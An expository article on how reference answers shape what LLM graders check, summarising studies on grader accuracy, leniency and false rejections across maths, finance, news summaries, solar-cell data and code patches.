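# Reference-Conditioned Grading: How a Reference Answer Shapes What a Grader Checks

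## What a reference answer is and how graders use it

In reference-conditioned grading, the grader sees a reference answer beside the answer it has to mark. A reference answer is one that somebody has supplied as correct or exemplary. The answer being marked is the candidate answer, which in most current uses is the output of a language model. The grader, also called a judge, verifier or evaluator, can be a person, a short program or a second language model. AI developers use the method to score models on benchmarks and to produce the rewards that train new ones.

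*JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) includes an example about a band, the Rosslyn Mountain Boys. In the question, the band has released two albums of its own, and the task is to work out how many it would have produced if it had made two more. The reference answer is a full sentence that shows the addition and gives the total as four albums. One candidate answer is just "4", and the other stops after "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced".

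A person would pass the first and fail the second. A program that counts shared words does the opposite. "4" has no word in common with the reference, which spells the number out, so its score on ROUGE-1, a measure of shared single words, is 0.00. The broken-off answer shares four words and gets 0.30. Zhu and colleagues ran seven automatic measures on the pair, some of them built on neural networks, and all seven put the fragment ahead. JudgeLM itself, a language model that they trained to grade, gave "4" a 10 and the fragment a 1. Its explanation does the sum: two albums and two more make four. (The question already contains both numbers, so a competent grader could get this one right with no reference at all. Many questions are less obliging.)

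In symbols, the grader is a function

v = J(q, r, c)

where q is the question, r the reference answer, c the candidate answer and v the verdict, which may be a yes or no or a score. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, define grading in almost exactly this form. Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, show the steps in practice. They put the three texts into one prompt, tell a language model to act as an impartial judge, and ask it for True or False with a short explanation. Three different models grade every answer this way and the majority verdict stands.

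### Four jobs for a reference

The formula does not specify what J should do when c differs from r, and the prompt may not either. Zhu and colleagues give two versions of their grading prompt, one with a reference and one without. Apart from the reference text itself, the only difference is the phrase "Based on the reference answer". The grader has to work out whether a different answer could also be right, and that depends on which of four purposes the reference serves.

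A reference answer may be an answer key, meaning that it is the only correct answer. For example, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, ask for the value of f(2) where f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14. The answer is 0, and any other value is wrong. A grader using a key still needs to allow some differences in form, such as "four albums" for "4", but not differences in content.

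A reference answer may be one acceptable answer among many. In *BLEU*, a paper on scoring machine translation, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) observe that a sentence typically has many perfect translations. They print three human translations of one Chinese sentence. One has "will forever heed Party commands" where another has "always to heed the directions of the party". In this setting, a difference from the reference means rather little, and the number of references matters a good deal. On their test set, a human translator scored 0.2571 against two reference translations and about a third higher, 0.3468, against four.

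A reference answer may be a checklist. Suppose an experienced reviewer lists four flaws in a scientific paper, and a language model then reviews the same paper. A grader can tick off the flaws that the model also found and deduct marks for any it missed. Unmatched points, which appear in the candidate but correspond to nothing in the reference, are harder to handle because the list alone doesn't show whether the model found a real flaw or invented one.

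Or the reference may fix the scoring scale. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) trained a grading model on a scale of 1 to 5 and defined the reference as an answer that would earn a 5. They had GPT-4 write two distinct top-scoring answers to each instruction and used one as the reference, so the training data also contains an answer that deserves full marks but differs from the reference. Zhu and colleagues do something similar when JudgeLM has only one answer to grade. They put the reference in the place of a first answer, give it full marks in advance, and have the model score the candidate against it. A candidate can differ from such a reference in nearly every sentence and still be as good.

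One reference answer can do several of these jobs at once, and a benchmark can mix questions that need different ones. Badshah and Sajjad's human data may show some of this. Their three annotators saw the same reference answers as the models and graded 100 questions from each of three datasets. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, where answers are typically concise, all three gave the same verdict on 93% to 99% of the answers. On TruthfulQA, whose questions call for fuller answers, they did so on only 82% to 86%. Either a looser fit between the reference and the range of acceptable answers or harder questions would produce that gap, and the data cannot separate the two.

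### Reference, evidence and rubric

Evidence is the material that settles whether a claim is true, such as a source article, a paper under review, or the result of running a program. When a grader marks a summary of a news article, the article is the evidence, and an editor's summary of it is a reference answer. If the editor misread a figure, the reference is wrong even though the article is right, and only a grader that opens the article can find out. The formula for BLEU, a translation measure, uses only the candidate and reference translations, so it can't check either against the source sentence.

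A rubric is a list of scoring criteria. Kim and colleagues give their grading model a rubric and a reference as separate inputs. Their rubric states one criterion and describes what earns each score from 1 to 5. One of their example criteria is whether a text is formal enough to send to one's boss. A grader can apply such a criterion to an answer unlike any written before, whereas a reference only helps through comparison.

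*From Generation to Judgment*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), groups principles, references and rubrics together as "rule augmentation" because all three can be pasted into a grader's prompt. That makes sense for a survey of prompting, but it obscures what each one allows the grader to check.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes four ways of grading responses during training, depending on the type of question. For maths problems with a fixed result, rules check the final answer, which the model must put in a set format such as a box. For programming problems, a compiler runs the code on test cases, which provide evidence of correctness without a reference solution. For questions with a known answer that can be worded freely, a language model checks whether the response matches it. For creative writing, which has no definitive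 answer, the language model grades using only the question and the response.

A reference answer embedded in other text is a borderline case because it looks like a source document to the grader. To test how JudgeLM performs without a tidy reference, Zhu and colleagues buried the reference answer inside randomly chosen paragraphs of 50 to 400 words. The grader's agreement with GPT-4's verdicts fell from 89.3% with the plain reference to 85.6% with the longest paragraphs. The combined text is still a reference because its one relevant sentence is a finished answer and the rest offers no supporting evidence.

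### Measures for answers and for graders

The 0.30 for the broken-off answer about the Rosslyn Mountain Boys is a convenient place to start, since anyone can work it out by hand. Precision is the share of the candidate that matches the reference. All four of its words do, so precision is 4/4, or 1. Recall is the share of the reference that the candidate contains: 4 of 23 words, or 0.17. F1 combines the two as

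F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which comes to 0.30. F1 is high only when both parts are high.

The same arithmetic works on whole points instead of words. Suppose the model's review lists five flaws, three of which are among the four the reviewer listed. Matching-based precision is 3/5, or 60%, reference-based recall is 3/4, or 75%, and F1 is 67%. The grader then reads the paper and confirms that the three shared flaws and one of the two unmatched points are real. Verified precision, the share of the candidate's points that hold up against the evidence, is 4/5, or 80%. If the paper has eight real flaws in all and the reviewer's list contains four of them, the coverage of the reference is 50%. The model also found four of the eight, so its recall is 75% against the list but 50% against all the real flaws.

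Other measures apply to the grader. A false rejection is a correct answer that the grader marks wrong, and a false acceptance is a wrong answer that it marks correct. Say a grader has marked 100 answers, of which 80 are in fact correct:

| | Marked correct | Marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 80 correct answers | 72 | 8 (false rejections) |
| 20 wrong answers | 6 (false acceptances) | 14 |

The false rejection rate is 8/80, or 10%, and the false acceptance rate is 6/20, or 30%. Plain accuracy is 86%, only six points above what a program would get by marking every answer correct. Balanced accuracy corrects for the imbalance between correct and wrong answers by averaging the grader's success on correct answers (90%) and on wrong answers (70%). That gives 80% for this grader and 50% for the program that passes everything. The grader's precision is 92% (72 of the 78 answers it passed were correct),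 and its recall is 90% (it passed 72 of the 80 correct answers).

All of these figures depend on knowing which answers are correct, and papers determine that differently. Zhu and colleagues count a JudgeLM verdict as right when it agrees with GPT-4's verdict, and on some other test sets when it agrees with a person's. Lee and colleagues count a verdict as right when it follows the reference, even when they have deliberately replaced the true reference with a false one. They pair every reference, true or false, with one candidate that matches it and one that does not, so their "accuracy" is a balanced accuracy, but it measures how often the grader follows the reference. Their experiment would therefore mark a grader wrong for using its own knowledge to reject a false answer that matches the reference, although most other experiments would treat that rejection as correct.

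### From word overlap to training reward

The oldest automatic graders in this line are now history, though their names still turn up in papers. Papineni and colleagues proposed BLEU in 2002 because human evaluation of translations could take weeks or months, while developers wanted to see the effect of daily changes. BLEU is at bottom a precision score on words and short phrases, with two repairs. A candidate that consists of "the" seven times has perfect word precision against "The cat is on the mat", so BLEU credits a word only as often as it occurs in a single reference, and the score drops from 7/7 to 2/7. A candidate that consists only of "of the" also has perfect precision, so BLEU multiplies the result by a penalty for brevity:

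BLEU = BP · exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

Here pₙ is the precision on phrases of n words, usually for n from 1 to 4, wₙ is the weight of each phrase length, and BP is the brevity penalty. The inventors chose not to use recall because it rewards nonsense when there are several references. For example, "I always invariably perpetually do" has higher recall than "I always do" because it contains more of the reference words.

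*ROUGE* (2004) did the same for summaries but emphasized recall. It counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with ideal summaries written by humans. Li and colleagues recount that later measures such as BERTScore and BARTScore used small neural language models to compare more than exact wording, but still had trouble assessing qualities such as helpfulness.

Starting in 2023, large language models took over much of the grading. Zheng and colleagues distinguished three ways of using one: comparing two answers, scoring a single answer, and reference-guided grading. They used reference-guided grading for maths because GPT-4 sometimes accepted wrong answers to problems it could solve by itself. Giving it a reference solution reduced these errors. Within months, JudgeLM and Prometheus introduced models trained to grade with a reference. The technique is now standard. *The Hitchhiker's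 Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists it as one of three common formats and recommends it for factual tasks where the grader's own knowledge may be unreliable.

By 2025 reference answers had also become a common source of training rewards. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with one reward for a correct answer and another for the right format. Other groups quickly copied the method. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of these replications, describes their data as pairs of a question and a ground-truth answer, and lists many projects that rewarded accuracy.

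During training, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the grader compares each with the reference and returns a number as the reward. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for a match and 0 for anything else, which is the rule *Visual-RFT* (2025) uses. The training algorithm then compares each reward with a baseline, which represents the score that could be expected. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, uses the group's average score as the baseline, as *Diversity-Aware Policy Optimization for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2025) explains. If one answer out of four matches the reference, the average is 0.25, so the matching answer is 0.75 above it and the other three are 0.25 below, before any rescaling. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the matching one more probable and answers like the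 others less probable, and repeats this over many thousands of questions. The reference text is never part of the model's input during this process, so it affects the model only through the reward.

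## What a grader gains from a correct reference

Without a reference, a grader has to work out what a correct answer would look like and then compare the candidate with it. A reference removes the first step, which matters most when the grader could not have worked out the correct answer alone.

Suppose a question asks what expense a company should report for 2023 on telephones it leases for its sales staff. The lease runs for two years from 1 April 2023, and the company pays $3,000 upfront and $9,000 at the end of each year of the lease. The accounting standard IFRS 16 lets a firm spread the payments for low-value items evenly over the lease. The total is $21,000, or $10,500 a year, so the expense for the nine months to December is $7,875. A candidate answers $3,000, because that is what the company paid in 2023. A grader that doesn't know the rule may find nothing wrong with this answer,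 but if it has the reference, it can see the error by comparing the two figures.

The question comes from BFF-Bench, a set of 160 business and finance questions that Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues built to measure how well language models grade correctness (*No Free Labels*, 2025). Experts in the field wrote the questions and reference answers by hand, taking roughly an hour per question, and other experts checked the references.

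### Questions the grader gets wrong

Krumdick and colleagues added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark, after correcting its references. Six language models answered all 200 questions, which gave 1,200 responses. Financial analysts marked each response as correct or incorrect, and the authors helped mark the MT-Bench responses. Five of the six models then graded the same responses. Because these models had also answered the questions, the authors knew which ones each grader could answer correctly.

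The graders saw no reference, their own answer to the question, or the expert's reference. In further runs, they saw a wrong reference, a randomly picked unrelated one, or one that GPT-4o had written and people had confirmed as correct. In single grading, the grader judged one response correct or incorrect. In pairwise grading, it picked the correct response from a pair with one correct and one incorrect response.

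The authors report agreement with the human verdicts as Cohen's κ, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = 1 − (1 − pₒ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The imaginary grader from the previous section got 86 of 100 verdicts right. Given how many answers it passed and how many were correct, it would have got 66.8% right by chance, so its κ is 0.58. The program that passes everything has a κ of 0.

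These are the values for single grading:

| Grader | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: own answer | Could answer: expert reference | Could not answer: no reference | Could not answer: own answer | Could not answer: expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
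| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, all five graders did little better than chance on questions they had got wrong themselves. The expert's reference raised GPT-4o from 0.16 to 0.81 on those questions. The margins of error are wide, about 0.14 either way for GPT-4o, but the gain is much larger. Using the graders' own wrong answers as references helped much less, as one would expect.

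The expert-reference column is fairly good evidence against the objection that the questions a grader fails are simply harder for anyone to grade. The questions and responses are the same and only the reference has changed, so difficulty evidently did not prevent accurate grading once the grader had the answer. With the expert reference, GPT-4o has a higher κ on the questions it failed (0.81) than on the rest (0.59), but this doesn't show that it grades hard questions better, because κ depends on the mix of correct and incorrect responses, which may differ between the two sets. Its F1 scores are nearly the same, at 0.84 on the questions it failed and 0.86 on the rest.

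Even a model that can answer a question may grade other answers to it poorly. Without a reference, GPT-4o reached only 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly, and every grader in the table improved on such questions when it saw the expert's reference. Zheng and colleagues had seen the same weakness in GPT-4 on maths problems. A reference probably helps by giving the grader something to rely on besides the candidate's own reasoning.

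### A weak grader with a good reference

Expert references made up for the weakness of Qwen 2.5 7B, the smallest of the five graders. With them, its overall κ in single grading was 0.63, while GPT-4o reached 0.47 with no reference and 0.52 with its own answers. The result held up when Krumdick and colleagues rewrote the prompts from scratch, but Qwen's lead did not carry over to pairwise grading. Its F1 with expert references was 0.85 in both tasks, while GPT-4o with its own answers scored 0.77 on single responses and 0.86 on pairs.

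Qwen could catch up because comparing two answers is easier than producing one, though it still requires some reading comprehension. Simple programs that were given the same expert references, and picked whichever response in a pair overlapped more with the reference, scored much lower than Qwen. ROUGE reached a κ of 0.26 and BLEU 0.15, while Qwen, also judging pairs, reached 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.63 on those it could not.

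The reference apparently doesn't have to be written by an expert. GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed were correct worked nearly as well as the experts' own, whereas wrong references did considerably worse. The authors recommend that anyone who uses references should at least verify them. That still requires someone who can tell whether an answer is right, but checking a draft is usually quicker than spending an hour writing one.

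A reference also makes a grader less biased toward its own answers. Models in the study passed more wrong answers when they had written them, and the expert's reference reduced both the errors and this difference. Badshah and Sajjad saw no significant self-preference in their experiments, where graders always had a reference. They also found that, with the reference, a model could accurately grade other answers to a question it had failed to answer itself.

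Agreement with the human graders in *No Free Labels* is an imperfect measure of success, because those graders also saw the expert references and were told to grade as if the reference were correct, even if they spotted an error in it. A model with the expert reference therefore worked from the same text as the humans it had to agree with, while a model without one did not. This hardly matters for final answers if the references are right. It matters more for the steps in between, because the humans were also told to fail a response whose steps disagreed with the reference. Both the humans and the model could therefore mark down a valid alternative route, and this would count as agreement. The references can also contain errors. One that the paper prints in full gets the appraised value of some securities wrong by about $6,000, although the final ratio still comes out at 34.53%.

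### Solar cells and a frontier grader

All five graders in *No Free Labels* date from 2024, and newer models may no longer need a reference answer. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) tested a frontier model, Claude Opus 5.5, and two small models. Their questions are about solar cells made from perovskites, a family of crystalline materials, and ask for quantities such as the median efficiency of a group of devices or the number of papers that meet some condition. They computed all 755 answers from a database of 45,441 device records, so no human grader had to decide what was correct.

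Six systems, all built on Qwen3-14B but with different retrieval methods, produced 4,530 answers to the questions. Each grader marked the answers in three ways: with the computed answer and a rule for how close a candidate had to be to it, with the passages and database queries that the answering system had retrieved, and with only the question and the candidate answer.

| Grader | What it saw | Agreement with computed truth | κ | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
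|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reference | 99.4% | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| | Retrieved material | 86.1% | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| | Neither | 84.9% | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reference | 88.4% | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| | Retrieved material | 67.7% | 0.226 | 30.1% | 40.9% |
| | Neither | 55.2% | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reference | 85.0% | 0.621 | 17.0% | 7.3% |
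| | Retrieved material | 70.5% | 0.248 | 25.6% | 44.5% |
| | Neither | 49.2% | 0.112 | 58.0% | 22.4% |

Only 20.4% of the answers were correct, so a grader that rejected everything would be right 79.6% of the time. Opus without a reference beat that baseline by about five points, but Qwen3-8B fell from 85.0% with the reference to 49.2% without it, far below the baseline. As in *No Free Labels*, the weaker grader did better with a reference than the stronger one did without. Qwen3-8B with a reference had a somewhat higher κ than Opus, a much stronger model, had without one.

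The retrieved passages did little for Opus, probably because they didn't contain the answer. Eight passages cannot establish a median taken over hundreds of papers. On questions about comparisons between materials and trends over time, Opus had a κ of at most 0.09 without the reference and at least 0.90 with it. More surprisingly, Opus also struggled with questions about a single paper, where it accepted 30.0% of the wrong answers even with the passages. A paper on solar cells typically reports efficiencies for control cells and secondary designs as well as for the best device, so a candidate answer can be wrong even when its figure appears in the right paper.

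A developer who looks only at the share of answers marked correct can miss errors of this kind. With the retrieved material, Opus marked 20.8% of the answers correct, almost exactly the true share, but it rejected a third of the correct answers and accepted about as many wrong ones.

Without a reference, the small graders even ranked the six systems wrongly. Both Qwen graders put the worst system first, though it was right only 4.2% of the time. Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of that system's wrong answers, and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3%. The system was Qwen3-14B itself, answering from memory without looking anything up, so its mistakes may have matched what the graders would have guessed, although the study does not test this explanation.

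Opus reached 99.4% in a condition that supplied both the computed answer and the scoring rule. Its verdicts were then checked against the same answer and rule, so it mainly had to apply them. A grader without the reference also lacked the rule, so it could not know that a median could be off by 5% but a count had to be exact. Some of the gap may come from that, but the experiment doesn't show how much. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) acknowledges a related problem in its own results. On 500 pairs from a task with one correct answer per question, a grader with the reference reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919, against 0.645 for a grader with neither the reference nor the relevant background knowledge. But a correct candidate in that test repeats the reference, which makes it easy to recognise. The reference does help the grader get more verdicts right, but this gain is weaker evidence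 that the grader has understood the answer.

### Too generous without a reference

Many graders are too lenient when they lack a reference answer. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested graders in three languages and found that, without a reference, they tended to give credit to wrong answers. Adding the reference to the prompt changed as many as 85% of the correct-or-incorrect verdicts in some settings. On a subset that people had also marked, the changes generally agreed with the human verdicts. Kranti and Vajjala suggest that anyone who plans to grade without references should first grade a sample with them to see how much the verdicts change.

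Graders show the same leaning when they score on a scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 graders rate responses to 5,000 prompts one at a time with no reference. Their scores bunched near the top of the scale, and the same response could get different scores on different runs. Its explanation is that most responses look strong in isolation. Showing the grader two responses together can help, since a weak answer is easier to spot beside a better one.

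A grader without a reference can also be too strict. On the solar-cell questions, Opus without a reference rejected 30.7% of correct answers and accepted 11.1% of wrong ones. A stronger model may be more willing to doubt a figure it cannot confirm, which is generally sensible but leads it to reject some correct answers. Whether the grader was too generous or too strict, the reference reduced both kinds of error.

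### Only questions with settled answers

The two experiments with the most detailed results both used questions whose answers could be settled in advance. Han and colleagues computed the answers. Krumdick and colleagues asked their experts for unambiguous questions and took only maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, leaving out tasks such as writing a travel blog about Hawaii. Kranti and Vajjala studied open-ended responses, but they too asked for a verdict of correct or incorrect and had a reference answer to test it against. With questions like these, a candidate that contradicts the reference is nearly always wrong, so the grader can rely on the reference.

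These experiments offer much less guidance on answers that could reasonably take many forms. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a reference summary of a news story led the grader to fault correct sentences. The experiments also don't test how a grader handles claims that the reference does not cover. The human graders in *No Free Labels* were told to mark a response correct if it agreed with the reference and anything it added was not obviously wrong based on the reference. A response could therefore get the telephone lease right, add a false statement about some other accounting rule, and pass. A model grader that also passed it would count as agreeing with the experts.

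## How comparison with the reference replaces inspection of the answer

The grader misses the false statement about accounting because it has no reason to check that statement. A grader with a reference answer can mark a response by comparing the two texts, and may never check whether the rest of the response is true.

### From a difference to an error

Suppose a newspaper reports that a council has voted 7–4 to close the Mill Road library, that the closure will save £200,000 a year, and that a clinic will open in the building in June. The reference summary is "The council will close the Mill Road library to save £200,000 a year." The candidate is "The council voted 7–4 to close the Mill Road library. A clinic will open there in May."

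The grader first picks out the reference's points, the closure and the saving, and looks for them in the candidate. It finds the closure but not the saving. It also finds three additions in the candidate, the vote, the clinic and the month. It must then decide which of these differences are errors.

The vote count is right and the month is wrong, but the reference mentions neither, so a grader can't use it to check either claim. The grader will reject the correct vote count if it treats every unmatched point as an error, and accept the wrong month if it lets unmatched points pass. Anyone with the article could check both claims in a few seconds.

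Contradictions are easier to check. If the candidate had put the saving at £2 million, the grader could have marked it wrong without opening the article, as long as the reference had the right figure.

(A language model may not work in exactly this order. The steps describe what marking by comparison involves, whoever does it.)

A grader that compares an answer with a reference skips several checks. It doesn't check whether points in the answer that are missing from the reference are true. It can check whether the reasoning supports the conclusion only if the reference shows its working, and even then it may mistake a valid alternative method for an error. It also assumes that the reference is correct and that the question makes sense.

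### A prompt that asks for the narrowing

Sometimes the grader skips these checks because its prompt requires it to. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues at Salesforce trained FARE, a family of grading models, on 2.5 million examples of five grading tasks (*Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, 2025). In one task, the grader uses a reference to decide whether the candidate is correct.

The grading prompt for this task includes the rule "The reference answer is always correct and the question is perfectly valid." Other rules tell the grader to compare only the final answer and ignore any errors in the reasoning. The prompt also has the grader start with the question and the reference before turning to the candidate answer. The two possible verdicts are [A] if the response is "consistent" and [B] if it is "incorrect". There is no separate verdict for a correct answer that is inconsistent with the reference.

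The same paper includes prompts for tasks without a reference, which require much more of the grader. When comparing two answers, it has to identify mistakes and inaccurate information in both. When marking a maths solution step by step, it has to assess each step and explain any error. The larger model, FARE-20B, does this well, scoring 84.4 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a grader can locate the faulty step in a solution. So if FARE-20B passes a solution with a faulty step but the right result, it may well be able to spot the faulty step and just be following its instructions.

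The instructions suit the way Xu and colleagues use FARE, which is to reward models in training, where the questions mostly have settled answers and the grader has to work fast. They report that models trained this way did up to 14.1% better than models trained with a string-matching program. Because FARE ignores the working, it won't reject a valid alternative method, which the human graders in *No Free Labels* could do, but it will also accept a right answer that rests on bad reasoning.

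### News summaries with and without the article

FARE's prompt leads the grader to overlook unmatched points. In the main reference experiment in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, the grader seems to have reported such points as errors instead.

The experiment used 310 news summaries from the FRANK dataset, in which people had labelled each sentence as factually right or wrong. The summaries contained 320 wrong sentences and 312 correct ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash read each summary three times and listed the errors it saw. A sentence counted as flagged if any reading listed an error in it. The conditions differed only in what the grader saw alongside the summary, which was the news article, a reference summary written by a person, both, or neither.

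| What the grader saw beside the summary | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 93% | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| Reference | about 95% | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Article and reference | 93% | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Precision here is the share of flagged sentences that really were wrong. A grader that flagged every sentence would get 0.506. (The "about 95%" follows from the other figures in its row.)

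Without the article or the reference summary, the grader flagged nearly everything. With the article, it found somewhat fewer errors but also cleared correct sentences, presumably because it could now find the passages that supported them. A reference summary can help in this way only with the content it includes. On its own, the summary did not improve the grader's performance, and the small drop from 0.565 to 0.552 is within the noise.

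The last row is more surprising because the grader still had the article, which contained everything it needed to clear the correct sentences. Yet adding the reference raised the number of correct sentences it flagged from about 95 to about 217. The article had increased precision by 0.195, and adding the reference lowered it by 0.160, or 82% of that gain. For balanced accuracy, the loss was 74% of the gain. The result held in two further runs with fresh verdicts, which gave balanced accuracies of 0.619 and 0.627.

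The paper suggests that a grader goes by the reference, even when it has the article, because comparing two summaries takes less effort. The summaries have the same form and similar length, so their sentences line up, whereas the grader has to search an article for the relevant passage and may not find one. This explanation is plausible, but the paper presents it as an interpretation, and nobody measured which text the grader relied on.

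The prompt could also be responsible. It was identical in all four conditions apart from the block of supplied text, and the wording is available only on request. If that block presented the reference as source material, it was reasonable for the grader to flag anything in a summary that the reference lacked. A grader told that the reference was one acceptable summary among many might have done better.

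A second experiment in the paper supports this. On answers written from retrieved passages, the grader made 12.4 false complaints per error-free answer when given no passages, 7.5 when given the right ones, and 20.9 when given passages from a different question. It apparently flags whatever the supplied text doesn't support, even if that text is unrelated to the answer.

### How much weight the summary result can bear

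All three authors work at a company, Hosho. They wrote down 83 testable predictions before the relevant runs, but in a private repository with no outside timestamp, so readers can't verify the dates. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 49 did not meet the standard they had set. They report every miss, which is to their credit, but the theory behind the predictions has a poor record.

Both predictions about references held. The first was that a grader with only the reference would flag at least 15 percentage points more of the correct sentences than a grader with only the article, and that its balanced accuracy would be at least 0.08 lower. The actual gaps were 54 points and 0.217. This prediction was made after the results for the article alone and for neither text had been seen, but before the results for the reference. The second prediction was that the score with both texts would be within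 0.03 of the score with the article alone, or lower. It would have held even if the reference had made no difference, so the large drop that occurred was not predicted.

Scoring adds some uncertainty because a small language model decided which sentences the grader's free-text complaints referred to, and no person checked its decisions. The paper also describes the reference summaries as correct but reports no check of them. A mistake in a reference would make a correct sentence look wrong for a different reason.

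The paper recommends against supplying a reference as evidence on open-ended tasks. Its results come from one grader and one set of summaries, which is limited support for such a broad rule, but the effect is large and appeared in every run of the experiment.

(The paper's most prominent result is a separate one. When a system revised its answers on the advice of a grader that lacked the relevant material, the answers often got worse. The language-model graders in those runs never saw a reference answer, so the result is no evidence about references.)

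### One acceptable answer or many

The same grader got the opposite result on questions with a single answer, where the reference helped it more than the source knowledge did. These questions are the 500 pairs from the previous section, taken from HaluEval QA, which pairs a correct answer to each question with a plausible false one. With only the question and the candidate, the grader's balanced accuracy was 0.645. Adding the reference raised it to 0.919, adding the source knowledge raised it to 0.852, and adding both raised it to about 0.903.

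The grader with the reference wrongly flagged only 4.4% of correct candidates, as expected, since correct candidates in this test repeat the reference. The share of false answers caught is a fairer comparison, and the gap is narrow, with 88.2% caught with the reference and 85.0% with the knowledge. This experiment was run after the committed predictions and is labeled exploratory, though two repeats gave almost the same figures.

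Comparing against 0.645 also overstates the gain, because the grader scored 0.790 when it saw only the candidate answer, without the question. Adding the question made it flag 54% of correct answers, up from 20%. The proposed explanation is that the question led the grader to come up with its own answer and use it as a reference. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this is a guess. If it is right, a grader can narrow its attention to a comparison even without being given a reference.

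The reference helped in one experiment and hurt in the other because differing from a correct reference meant an answer was wrong in the first but not necessarily in the second. If the question is where someone was born, and the reference answer is Lisbon while the candidate's is Porto, they can't both be right, so a grader with a correct reference loses nothing by skipping further inspection. If the task is to summarize the library story, the reference may mention the saving while the candidate mentions the vote, and both summaries can be right.

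Let A be the set of acceptable answers, r the reference and c the candidate. The grader needs to know whether c belongs to A, but comparison only shows whether c means the same as r. If r belongs to A, a match is enough to accept c, but a mismatch is enough to reject c only if every answer in A means the same as r. If A contains answers with other meanings, a grader that rejects every mismatch will wrongly reject them.

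A single response can contain some parts that must match the reference and others that can differ from it and still be correct. In the telephone lease question, the expense has to be $7,875, but a response can explain it in several ways and add other true remarks about the accounts. A grader can safely check the figure against the reference, but not the explanation or the added remarks.

This condition fits both results, but *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* does not isolate it. The summaries and the questions also differ in length, in subject and in how the grader reported errors. A cleaner experiment would vary only the number of acceptable answers.

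### Many ways to fix a bug

The best evidence that a reference does no harm comes from code, even though programmers can usually fix a bug in several ways, which should make grading code similar to grading summaries.

Guan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Cycle*, gave AI agents 489 problems from real software projects. Their grader, SWE-Judge, is itself an agent, built on Claude Opus 4.5. It reads the submitted code, runs tests, and normally sees the project's official fix, called the reference patch. To find out whether the patch made SWE-Judge reject valid alternatives, they had it grade thousands of submissions both with and without it. These are the error rates for two of the tasks, fixing the code and writing tests for the fix:

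| Task | False acceptances with reference | False acceptances without | False rejections with reference | False rejections without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing the code | 8.7% | 14.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Writing tests | 35.2% | 34.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

On code, the reference apparently removed more than a third of the false acceptances and caused almost no false rejections. It made no real difference on test writing. Guan and colleagues conclude that the reference makes the grader more precise without making it more rigid.

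Code might escape the problem with summaries for two reasons. First, SWE-Judge uses the bug report and the reference patch to identify what a fix must do, including the edge cases it must handle, and then checks the submission against those requirements. Programs can differ a great deal while the required behaviour stays much the same. Second, SWE-Judge runs the code, which gives it evidence that doesn't come from the reference. When the reference was missing, its scores based on running the code hardly changed, and nearly all of the change came from its reading of the code.

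SWE-Judge does recognise some fixes that differ from the reference. In one case from Valkey, a database project, the official fix edits a table of commands, while the agent's fix checks the command that is running. SWE-Judge had the official fix as its reference, judged the two equivalent and gave the agent full marks.

### Whether the script favours the reference

The error rates in the table depend on which submissions count as correct, which Guan and colleagues determined with a script that runs a fixed set of tests. Elsewhere in the paper, they argue that such scripts are unreliable. The script gave the Valkey fix a zero. People reviewed 371 cases in which the script and SWE-Judge disagreed, and they agreed with SWE-Judge in 98.6% of them and with the script in 0.5%. In a larger set of 3,267 disagreements, the researchers attributed 36.0% to an overly strict script that either rejected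 a working alternative to the reference patch or gave no credit for a partial fix.

This undermines the test they wanted to run. Suppose the script rejects a correct fix that looks nothing like the reference patch. If SWE-Judge accepts the fix, the table shows a false acceptance. If SWE-Judge also rejects it, the two agree and the table shows no error, so a false rejection caused by the reference is hidden whenever the script makes the same mistake. Some of the drop from 14.3% to 8.7% could even consist of valid fixes that SWE-Judge accepted only when it had no reference.

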